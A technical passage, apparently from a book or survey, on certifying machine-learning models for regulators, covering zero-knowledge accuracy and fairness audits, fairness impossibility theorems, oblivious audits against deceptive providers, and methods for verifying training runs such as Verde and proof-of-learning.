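With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.02$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007. Suppose the regulator's target is a true error of at most 5%. It then accepts any model with an observed error of up to 7%, which is 700 mistakes in the sample. A model that meets the target fails this audit with probability at most 0.0007. A model whose true error exceeds 9% passes with probability at most 0.0007, plus the negligible chance that the bank fakes the proof. If a model passes, the regulator can therefore conclude that its true error is at most 9%. Models with a true error between 5% and 9% may pass or fail.

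Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 40,000 loans and $\delta=0.01$, the risk is the same, but the regulator can accept an error rate of up to 6% on the sample and conclude that the rate on new loans is at most 7%. The bank's work to produce the proof typically grows with the size of the sample, so a tighter conclusion requires more work from both sides.

The 9% figure is also more cautious than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every error rate and is loose when mistakes are rare. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that a model with a true error of 7.9% would already have less than a 0.0007 chance of making 700 or fewer mistakes. The regulator could therefore conclude from the same audit that the true error is at most about 7.9%.

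These probabilities apply to a single audit. If a bank may submit a new model after each failure, then by the same inequality, a hundred attempts with bad models could give it up to a 6.5% chance of passing at least once. The regulator should limit the number of attempts or use a larger sample to reduce the risk of each one.

It also needs a new sample for every audit, because the bank sees the old one in the second step. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor keep collecting fresh data, audit the model continuously on real users' cases, or use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.

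Fresh data are especially hard to get for loans, because it can take five years to find out whether a borrower has repaid a five-year loan. The regulator could use old records that the bank has never seen, such as those of other lenders, but then $D$ is the population of those lenders' customers. The guarantee covers the bank's own applicants only if they resemble those customers.

The same protocol works for a gap in approval rates between two groups, with a somewhat wider margin. It doesn't work for privacy, which depends on the training procedure and on data that the bank itself must supply.

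### After the population changes

Nothing in the protocol limits the error on a different population $D'$. The regulator can derive a limit only by assuming something about how much the population will change. Suppose it assumes that at least 90% of next year's applicants will still come from $D$, while the rest may be of an entirely new kind. In the worst case the model is wrong about all the new ones, so

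$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h)\;\le\;0.9\cdot\mathrm{err}_D(h)+0.1.$$

A guarantee of 9% on $D$ thus becomes a guarantee of 18.1% on $D'$. The calculation is certain, but the 90% is a forecast about the economy and the bank's marketing, and no proof about the weights can support it. A regulator worried about a recession has to repeat the audit with newer cases, or sample from loans made during an earlier recession and name that population in the claim.

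### Large language models

The zkLLMPoT system, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, applies the same sequence to language models. The auditor fixes a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores before the developer commits to the weights, and picks texts as test cases after the commitment.

By default, the score is the next-token loss. A token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions. The auditor can instead score the model's answers to a set of questions, or ask for proof that the committed model does better than an earlier committed version.

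The certificate covers only this evaluation, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". A developer who had copied a competitor's weights could obtain the same certificate.

Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one graphics processor for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Across all the models in the study, a 104-fold increase in size made proving only 8.3 times slower. The auditor needs less than half a second to check a proof, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per model.

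Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, so the totals cover only the operations they included. Each total is for a single text of 512 tokens, roughly a page. At those speeds, an audit with 10,000 texts would take five to seven days for the smaller models and about 15 days for the largest, if the proofs ran one after another on a single processor. A developer with a hundred processors could finish in a few hours.

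To turn a proved score into a claim about a distribution, the auditor has to draw the texts at random and apply a bound like Hoeffding's. The tokens within a text depend on each other, so a text of 512 tokens counts as one sample, not 512. Hoeffding's inequality also requires scores with a known range, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. The next-token loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The auditor would therefore need to cap the loss or use questions with right and wrong answers.

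Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on which texts an auditor chooses. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on specialist text reduced a model's loss on biomedical writing from 1.32 to 0.99. The same kind of training raised the loss on the original mix of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor could therefore correctly certify an improvement by sampling only biomedical papers, or a decline by sampling general text.

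### Proofs based on how a network works

Sampling always leaves some risk of an unlucky draw. A verifier can avoid this risk if the input distribution has an exact mathematical definition, because the weights then determine the true accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy for very small transformers. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. All $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, are equally likely.

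The most obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across 151 trained models, but the number of inputs grows rapidly with the size of the task. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model.

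To design such programs, they used mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a network's internal workings. They found that a model's attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

This understanding saves a lot of work. One program looks only at inputs with at most three different numbers, assumes the least favourable order, and derives a bound for all other inputs from these. Programs that use more of the explanation are shorter still, but their bounds are weaker:

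| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its separate pathways and check each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what each pathway does | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small effects of each part of the network that look like noise. These effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful combination of them. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the method.

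Later research has used the proofs partly to grade explanations of networks. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. Wu and colleagues found an example in 2025 with models that learn group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes addition on a clock face. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

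Until recently, somebody had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few recognisable features. The proof follows this simplified description from layer to layer and keeps track of how far it may have drifted from the real model. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ limits the drift before layer $l$, then the drift after it is at most

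$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference and $e_l$ limits the new error that the description introduces there. These errors compound quickly. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer.

The researchers tested crosscoders on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual layers but none for the whole model. Part of the new error arises because the proof treats features one at a time, while a single neuron often responds to several at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by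 20%. The method is still far from proving anything useful about the accuracy of a commercial language model.

The loan model poses a further problem, because nobody can write down the exact distribution of applicants. The bank could use a list of past applications as the distribution, but then a proof would establish the model's accuracy only on those applications.

### Certificates of directional sharpness

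*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* takes an indirect approach that needs no test data. It concerns the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Nobody can calculate this gap without knowing the data distribution, so the researchers look for a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with it.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss. Researchers call the resulting solution sharp if small changes to the weights would raise the loss steeply, and flat otherwise. They have found that flat solutions tend to do better on new data. However, older measures of sharpness are calculated at a single point and can miss a steep slope just beside it.

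Directional sharpness tests the surroundings as well. The calculation starts from the finished weights and draws a small batch of training examples. It estimates how much the loss on this batch could rise if the weights moved a short distance $\rho$. In the simplest version, this estimate is $s_t=\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_t\rVert$, where $L_t$ is the loss on the batch and $\nabla L_t$ is its gradient. The calculation then changes the weights slightly, using a training method that seeks out flat regions, and repeats the measurement with another batch. After five or ten such steps, the result is

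$$\mathrm{Std}_t\,\log\!\left(\frac{s_t^2}{L_t}+\epsilon\right),$$

the standard deviation of the readings, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm defined. In a broad flat region the readings hardly vary, but near a steep slope they jump around.

The bank proves in zero knowledge that this value is at most a threshold $\tau$ for its committed weights and training data. A public random seed determines the batches, so the bank can't pick ones that lower the value.

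Across 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.90 with the measured generalization gap, depending on the batch size, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The older measures in the comparison reached 0.64 at most. The researchers also built pairs of sound and faulty classifiers that did equally well on the available accuracy test. In one pair, both models scored 90% on a test set of 100 images, but on the full test set the sound model scored 88% and the faulty one 75%. Directional sharpness was about 3.5 times as high for the faulty model. In four other kinds of comparison, including one with mislabelled training data, it was 4 to 16 times as high for the faulty model.

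The proof would also take far less time than a proof of the entire training run. For VGG-11, an image classifier, the researchers estimate that it would take 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes through the training data would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They extrapolated both numbers from published figures for another system.

A valid certificate proves the value of the measure, but that value is correlated only empirically with performance on new data. By the accompanying theorem, the expected sharpness stays within a fixed limit near a stable solution, and exponential growth means the solution is unstable. The theorem doesn't guarantee a small gap when the value is low. The verifier also has to choose $\tau$ by trying the measure on models of known quality for the same kind of task.

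A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can do equally badly on its training data and on new data. All 1,152 classifiers had a very low training loss, so for them a small gap meant good performance on new data. A regulator would also have to ask the bank to prove that its model's training loss is low.

The certificate's most serious limit is that it relies on the committed training data being authentic. Luck and colleagues used manipulated training data to get inaccurate models through an audit. If the regulator can't establish where the bank's records came from, a fresh sample drawn after the commitment is much stronger evidence for a claim about new applicants.

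## Fairness: which formula is proved

A model with a low error rate can still make mistakes that mostly harm one group. Researchers have proposed many formulas for fairness, and a proof covers only the one that the prover and verifier wrote down.

Call two groups of applicants A and B, write $h(x)=1$ for an approval, and let $y=1$ if the applicant would repay. *Demographic parity* requires the approval rates to differ by at most a tolerance $g$:

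$$\big|\Pr[h(x)=1\mid A]-\Pr[h(x)=1\mid B]\big|\le g.$$

*Equal error rates*, also known as equalized odds, compares like with like. Those who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must those who would default:

$$\Pr[h(x)=1\mid y=c,\,A]=\Pr[h(x)=1\mid y=c,\,B]\quad\text{for } c=0 \text{ and } c=1.$$

*Individual fairness* requires the same decision for similar people:

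$$h(x')=h(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le r,$$

where the distance $d$ ignores protected attributes such as sex.

Demographic parity and equal error rates are defined over an audit set or a distribution, while individual fairness is defined over a region around one applicant. To check demographic parity, the regulator needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. Equal error rates also depend on who would have repaid, which is unknown for refused applicants. Checking individual fairness requires only the model and an agreed distance measure.

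The protocol for auditing accuracy on a fresh random sample can also extend a group formula to new applicants, but the margin of error depends heavily on the number sampled from the smaller group. With 5,000 applicants from each group, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true gap in approval rates within 5.7 percentage points of the observed one, with a failure probability of about 0.001. If only 500 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the smaller group, the margin grows to 11 points.

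### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The table compares four ways of deciding, with group A listed first in each cell.

| Decisions | Approved | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Repayment among the approved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 50 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0 |
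| Best 35 from each group | 35 / 35 | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% | 100% / 57% | 30 |
| Lottery (on average) | 35 / 35 | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% | 50% / 20% | 91 |
| An imperfect model | 50 / 20 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 28 |

A perfect predictor has equal error rates, since it makes no errors, but its parity gap is 30 points. Approving 35 people from each group closes the gap, but the bank must then refuse at least 15 people in group A who would have repaid and approve at least 15 in group B who will default. Approving any other equal number from each group also leads to at least 30 mistakes, so exact parity limits accuracy on these 200 applicants to at most 85%.

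The lottery satisfies both group formulas, at the price of ignoring everything the bank knows. Unfortunately this is the only way to satisfy both exactly. If a share $p$ of a group would repay, its approval rate is

$$p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are the approval rates among those who would repay and those who would default. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different $p$, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. An applicant's ability to repay then makes no difference to the chance of approval.

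### The incompatibility theorems

Two better-known results concern a further requirement, that predictions should be equally reliable for both groups. Both results followed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

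Chouldechova showed in 2016 why both statements could be true. Let PPV be the share of approved applicants who repay. For any group,

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same PPV, they can't also have equal error rates, unless every approved applicant repays or the model approves nobody who would repay. In the loan example, $p/(1-p)$ is 1 for group A and ¼ for group B. The imperfect model in the table has the same PPV and TPR for both groups, so its FPR must be four times as high in group A as in group B.

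Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem in the same year for models that output a probability of repayment. They considered three conditions. First, in each group, the share of applicants with a given score who repay must equal that score. Second, people who would repay must have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who would default must also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the model predicts perfectly. They also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the repayment rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

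These theorems follow from arithmetic, so they apply to a human loan officer as much as to a neural network. They rule out certain combinations of fairness certificates whenever the groups' repayment rates differ and prediction is imperfect, as in almost any real loan portfolio.

### Fair training of decision trees

A decision tree sorts applications using a series of yes-or-no questions. Ordinary training picks questions by their information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about repayment. But an answer may also reveal information about the applicant's sex. Suppose 100 women and 100 men reach a question about part-time work, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men answer yes. The answer provides 0.28 bits of information about sex, out of a maximum of 1. A question about missed payments to which 55 women and 45 men answer yes provides 0.007 bits.

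*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) limits this second kind of information gain at every question. The bank trains a tree under the limit and proves in zero knowledge that it did so. The system supports both demographic parity and equal error rates, and it extends to models made of several trees. In experiments on four datasets, including one on credit-card defaults, a company could certify its tree in less than two minutes.

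The limit made trees fairer in these experiments, but it doesn't by itself bound the gap between groups, because small leaks can add up along a path through the tree. The proof therefore also checks the fairness of the finished tree, but only on the data the bank committed to. Luck and colleagues note that the system assumes this data is genuine, so a dishonest bank could pass with manipulated records, as in the accuracy audits. They suggest running the fairness check on data the auditor samples instead of the training data, though nobody seems to have built this version yet.

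The certificate also doesn't show which tree the bank uses afterwards. To show that, the bank would have to attach to each decision a proof that it came from the certified tree.

### A certificate for one applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reduces individual fairness to local robustness, a closely related property. It sets the applicant's sex to each possible value in turn, calculates how far the other details can change before the decision changes, and reports the smallest of these distances.

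Take the small loan model from the section on robustness, and add an input $s$ that is 0 for men and 1 for women:

$$f(x,s)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.4s).$$

For an applicant with $x=(1,\,0.5)$, the score is 1 for a man and 0.6 for a woman, so the model approves both. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into pieces with flat sides, and its score is linear within each piece. FairProof starts in the applicant's piece and examines the nearest side first, measuring straight-line distance. For a man, this is the line $x_1=x_2$, at a distance of 0.35. The decision doesn't change there, so the search continues into the neighbouring piece. The next nearest side is $x_2=0$, at a distance of 0.5, where the score reaches zero and the search ends. For a woman, the score reaches zero at $x_2=0.2$, only 0.3 away. The certificate is the smaller of the two distances, 0.3. Any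 man or woman whose income and job tenure are less than 0.3 from this applicant's gets a loan.

The bank proves in zero knowledge, without repeating the whole search, that the search began in the right piece, that each distance is correct, that each new piece borders the last, that the algorithm took the sides in order of distance, and that it stopped at a decision boundary. Two further checks confirm the smallest distance and the decision. To save work, FairProof measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains a side. This is never greater than the distance to the side itself, so the certified value may be too low but never too high.

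The tested networks had two hidden layers, with at most eight neurons in one and two in the other. On a German dataset of loan applications, a proof took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and was 43.5 kilobytes in size. Across all the tests, the longest proof took about four minutes to produce and the slowest check took about three seconds, according to a blog post by the researchers' group, UCSD ML (2024). The proof also reveals how many sides the search examined. Before serving any customers, the bank has to prepare a point for every piece, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

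The same reduction works with faster robustness tools, since a bank can produce one region certificate for each sex. Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA and FairProof on the same network, which had two hidden layers of eight and two neurons. PANDA needed 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, but its proof was larger and took longer to check. FairProof couldn't run on their smallest network for handwritten digits.

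A certificate of individual fairness doesn't rule out large disparities between groups. If the loan model doesn't take sex as an input, both distances are the same and the certificate proves only robustness. The model could still refuse most women because they work part-time, since the distance treats part-time and full-time applicants as different. The perfect predictor in the table could have strong certificates for every applicant and still have a parity gap of 30 points.

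### Group fairness during use

A certificate issued before deployment depends on the data used for it and on the bank continuing to use the same model. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address both problems by checking the decisions that real customers receive. OATH works with any model that turns a score into a yes or no, in three phases:

1. **Certification.** The bank commits to its model and a calibration dataset, and chooses a passing score for each group so that the fairness gap is small. It then proves in zero knowledge that the gap on this dataset is at most $g$.
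2. **Use.** The customer signs the application and the bank signs its answer. The customer's software also sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of both.
3. **Audit.** The bank commits to all the applications and answers, and proves that the gap among them is at most $g$. The auditor then picks $\nu$ records at random from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the certified model gave this answer and that the record matches the customer's fingerprint.

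The sample is enough because a bank can't hide a large gap by changing only a few records. A false record changes the approval rate of a group of $N$ people by at most $1/N$. To shift the measured gap by $\varepsilon$, the bank must therefore falsify at least a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the records in one of the groups. The probability that the audit misses all of them is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

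With 3,800 records from each group, a bank that hides one percentage point escapes detection with a probability of about 5 in a billion, and one that hides a quarter of a point with a probability of 0.9%. These probabilities don't depend on how many customers the bank has, so the work per customer falls as the bank grows.

On a laptop, certifying a logistic regression model took less than three minutes for 45,222 records, and the audit took about 83 minutes. Each customer waited about a quarter of a second. For an image classifier with 42.5 million weights and a million queries, Franzese and colleagues estimate about 115 days of computing in total. A separate proof for every answer would take about 17 years. *FairZK* (2025), which also concerns group fairness, likewise warns that simply putting a fairness test inside a zero-knowledge proof doesn't scale.

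OATH assumes that the bank, the auditor and the customers don't collude, that the bank can't invent customers, and that applicants tell the truth about themselves. The auditor learns how many applicants came from each group. The later version of the work, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi et al., 2025), emphasises that such audits still work when the population shifts, though they check the bank's decisions only after it has made them.

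The protocol also has versions for equal error rates, but for new loan applications the regulator could realistically audit only parity, because nobody knows yet who will repay. The separate passing scores also conflict with individual fairness. If group B has the lower passing score, an applicant whose score falls between the two would be approved as a member of B and refused as a member of A. A FairProof certificate for that applicant would have a distance of zero.

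### Audits that hide the questions

Many audits involve no proof. The regulator sends test applications to the bank's system and counts the approvals, but the bank can recognise the test and approve more of the applications than it usually would. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparable case reported by Reuters, in which Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the results.

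In an audit with 200 applications from each group, falsifying only two decisions hides a gap of one percentage point.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the bank and the regulator agree on a much larger set of candidate applications. The bank runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The regulator looks up the answers for a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. The regulator sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the desired position and 0 elsewhere. The bank multiplies its database by this list without decrypting it, and only the regulator can decrypt the result. A lookup takes about a millisecond in a database large enough for a million yes-or-no answers.

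A dishonest bank no longer knows which answers to falsify, so it has to change answers throughout the larger set. To detect this, the regulator includes some "canaries", applications whose honest answers the regulator already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the bank gives a different answer for a canary, it has cheated.

The next table gives the probability that an auditor with 50 canaries catches a provider that hides half of its parity gap, if 80% of the canaries go unrecognised.

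| Data and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Credit-card defaults, by marital status | 8% | 15% |
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rate roughly doubles, but the provider would probably still escape detection in most of these cases. In the hate-speech data, the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so a few false answers are enough to close its gap.

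Godinot and colleagues calculated these rates from their formulas and did not observe them in real audits. The doubling also depends on how cautious the provider is. Because the provider can't see the sample, it needs a safety margin, and the calculated margin exceeds the permitted gap for all seven combinations of data and groups in the study. The calculation therefore has the provider erase its entire gap instead of half, which doubles the share of false answers. But the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, which may be more than the provider needs. A provider willing to take more risk could falsify fewer answers, and the advantage over an ordinary audit would shrink.

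A zero-knowledge proof on a committed model is stronger than hidden queries, because it leaves no opportunity to falsify answers. But hidden queries need little computation and work with any model, so a regulator could use them where proofs are still too slow.

### Who chooses the formula

A sceptic may object that fairness certificates mostly help companies advertise their most favourable results. A bank with the perfect predictor would offer a valid certificate of equal error rates without mentioning its 30-point parity gap. If the bank instead approved the best 35 applicants from each group, it would offer an equally valid certificate of parity without mentioning that creditworthy people had a 70% chance of approval in one group and 100% in the other.

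Besides the formula, a bank could choose to its advantage which groups to compare and whether to compare their approval rates by difference or by ratio. If it approves all older men and young women but no young men or older women, and the four groups are equally large, its approval rates are equal by sex and by age. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, although members of the first group are twice as likely to get a loan.

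The prover shouldn't choose the formula. A law or the verifier can fix it, along with the groups, the tolerance and the data source, before the bank commits to its model. For instance, the US government's 1978 hiring guidelines treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The perfect predictor would fail that test, with a ratio of two-fifths. The European AI Act sets no such number for loan models, so a regulator there would have to supply one.

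*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to fix the test data in advance. It combines a commitment to the model with joint coin tossing, so that neither side can manipulate the data, and completes the audit before any customer uses the model. For a model with 100 small decision trees and a dataset of 10,000 samples, the proof takes 42 seconds to produce and two seconds to check.

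I think this reply succeeds against cherry-picking by the bank, but it leaves the regulator with a choice that mathematics can't make.

A bank could satisfy a rule that requires only parity by approving the best 35 applicants from group A and a random 35 from group B. On average, 28 of those 35 group B borrowers would default. By the theorems above, no useful model could satisfy a rule that requires every formula at once.

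A regulator could avoid relying on one formula by asking the bank to prove totals instead of a threshold. For each group in the audit set, the bank would reveal how many people the committed model approves and refuses among those who repaid and those who defaulted, and prove that these totals are correct. The eight numbers determine the approval rates, error rates and PPV of both groups, and reveal very little about the weights. The regulator could then see how much of one kind of fairness the bank had given up for another.

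## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Certificates of robustness, accuracy and fairness describe the finished weights, so a regulator that wants to know whether the bank trained its model on the records it declared needs separate evidence for the equation $h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}})$. In the simplest approach, the bank hands over the training data, the code with all its settings, the starting weights and the random seed, which is the number from which the computer derives every random choice in the run, such as the order of the records. The regulator then repeats the run. If it gets exactly the same weights, the declared training process does produce this model.

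This proof needs no cryptography, but it takes as much computation as the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that checked every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. An honest bank can also fail the test, because two training runs with the same recipe often produce different weights.

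### Why honest runs differ

Training a neural network consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers, and rounding makes such sums depend on the order of the operations, as in the earlier double-precision example. In the 32-bit format common in training, much smaller numbers are enough. Around 100 million, the numbers that the format can represent are 8 apart, so

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0,\qquad(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1.$$

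An ordinary processor that adds a list of numbers from start to finish always adds them in the same order. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among thousands of threads that run in parallel, then combines their partial sums. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that the order differs between types of GPU because their memory delays differ and because they have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so software splits the work differently. With the right settings, they could get identical results every time on one type of GPU, but the same data, seed and software gave a different model on another type.

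The differences start out tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this growth in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). When they repeated a single training step for a small image classifier, the weights were almost the same. When they repeated all 200 passes through the data, with the same starting weights and the same order of images, the result was about 96% as far from the original as a model trained independently from different starting weights. Software settings meant to remove randomness lowered this to 57%, but they slowed training and didn't help with a larger network.

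Two parties who run the same training can get identical weights if they agree on how to handle the rounding. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) is therefore too pessimistic in concluding that nobody can validate a claim about a model's origin by retraining it. The paper's prototype instead uses a security chip in the server to certify which code and data went into a run and which weights came out.

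### Making two runs match exactly

One remedy is to fix the order of operations on all hardware. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that does this. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps calculates many entries in parallel but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order.

This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer on a powerful GPU and 374% longer on a smaller one. The library also required 32-bit numbers and a single GPU for each run, but developers train large models on many GPUs and often use numbers with fewer bits. The same principle has since worked for OPEN-1B, the replayable model with 1.6 billion weights.

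Srivastava and colleagues let the order of operations vary and remove its effects by rounding. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This usually erases the differences, but sometimes the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. As a simplified example, if both round to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU calculates 2.5001 while the auditor's calculates 2.4999, the trainer gets 3 and the auditor gets 2. The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

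An auditor who copied every rounding decision would introduce new errors. If the trainer calculates 2.9999 and the auditor 3.0001, both should round to 3. But the trainer rounds up to reach 3, and an auditor who copied that direction would get 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its number is close enough to the halfway point between two possible rounded values.

With this method, three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is the main overhead. For the language model, the record took up about 20 megabytes per step after compression, or 200 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 steps. The auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions in each step, but the trainer can't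 tell in advance which ones.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will always stay small enough for this to work. A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding directions to suit itself. With 20 roundings that could go either way, it could pick from about a million slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that any of these would contain a harmful feature of the trainer's choice, since all come from the declared data and settings, but they leave the question open.

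### Finding the first disagreement

If honest runs always match, a mismatch shows that somebody deviated from the recipe, and a verifier with very little computing power can find out who. In Verde, a client gives the same training job to at least two companies. If they return the same weights, the client accepts them. Otherwise, a referee looks for the first point where their runs differ.

Suppose each company has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps of an 8,000-step run and sends the referee a hash of each one. If the hashes agree up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200, both companies repeat those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference, and the companies repeat those 20 steps, saving a checkpoint after each one. The referee then knows the exact step at which their results diverged, and the companies have repeated only about 5% of the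 run.

Each company then sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the companies agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs that operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the companies disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's specification.

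The client gets the correct model as long as at least one company is honest. If all of them collude and return the same false weights, there is no dispute and the client accepts the result. The method at least doubles the cost of training because two companies do the work, but Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of an ordinary run. They estimate that a cryptographic proof would cost at least 10,000 times as much. A regulator could use Verde by having an independent data centre repeat the bank's run, but the data centre would then see the bank's records.

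### Repeating a few segments

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the verifier repeats only short segments of the training run, in which rounding differences have little time to grow. The repeated results don't have to match the originals exactly.

During training, the prover logs the weights at regular intervals. For every step it also logs which training examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp. The hashes prevent the prover from inventing suitable data later.

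The verifier first checks the starting weights. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from a lucky set of random weights. A statistical test compares the starting weights with the random distribution that the prover says it used. The test could detect that weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one network and after a single step for another. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

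For each pass through the data, the verifier then repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. A forger who wants to save computation has to reach the final model in fewer, larger changes than honest training usually makes.

A segment passes if the repeated weights end up within a distance $\delta$ of the logged ones. This tolerance has to satisfy

$$\varepsilon_{\max}<\delta<d_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

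where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest difference that arises when someone repeats an honest segment, and $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distance between two models trained independently for the same task. The verifier has to measure both for the hardware, model and data in question. In the experiments, one checkpoint per pass through the data kept the differences well below $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and many developers save that many anyway.

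Later researchers found ways to forge logs that pass these checks with less computation than honest training, as *SciCheck* notes.

### Looking for traces of the training data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop forgers who want to spend less on computing than the original trainer did. Choi and colleagues address a harder case, in which a developer wants to hide forbidden training data from a government and may be willing to spend much more.

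The first measure is to derive the random seed from hashes of all the training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single bit of the data changes both. A forger can therefore no longer start close to the desired model or craft examples that push the weights in a convenient direction.

They also found a cheap way to check every segment without repeating it. Language models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, Choi and colleagues calculate

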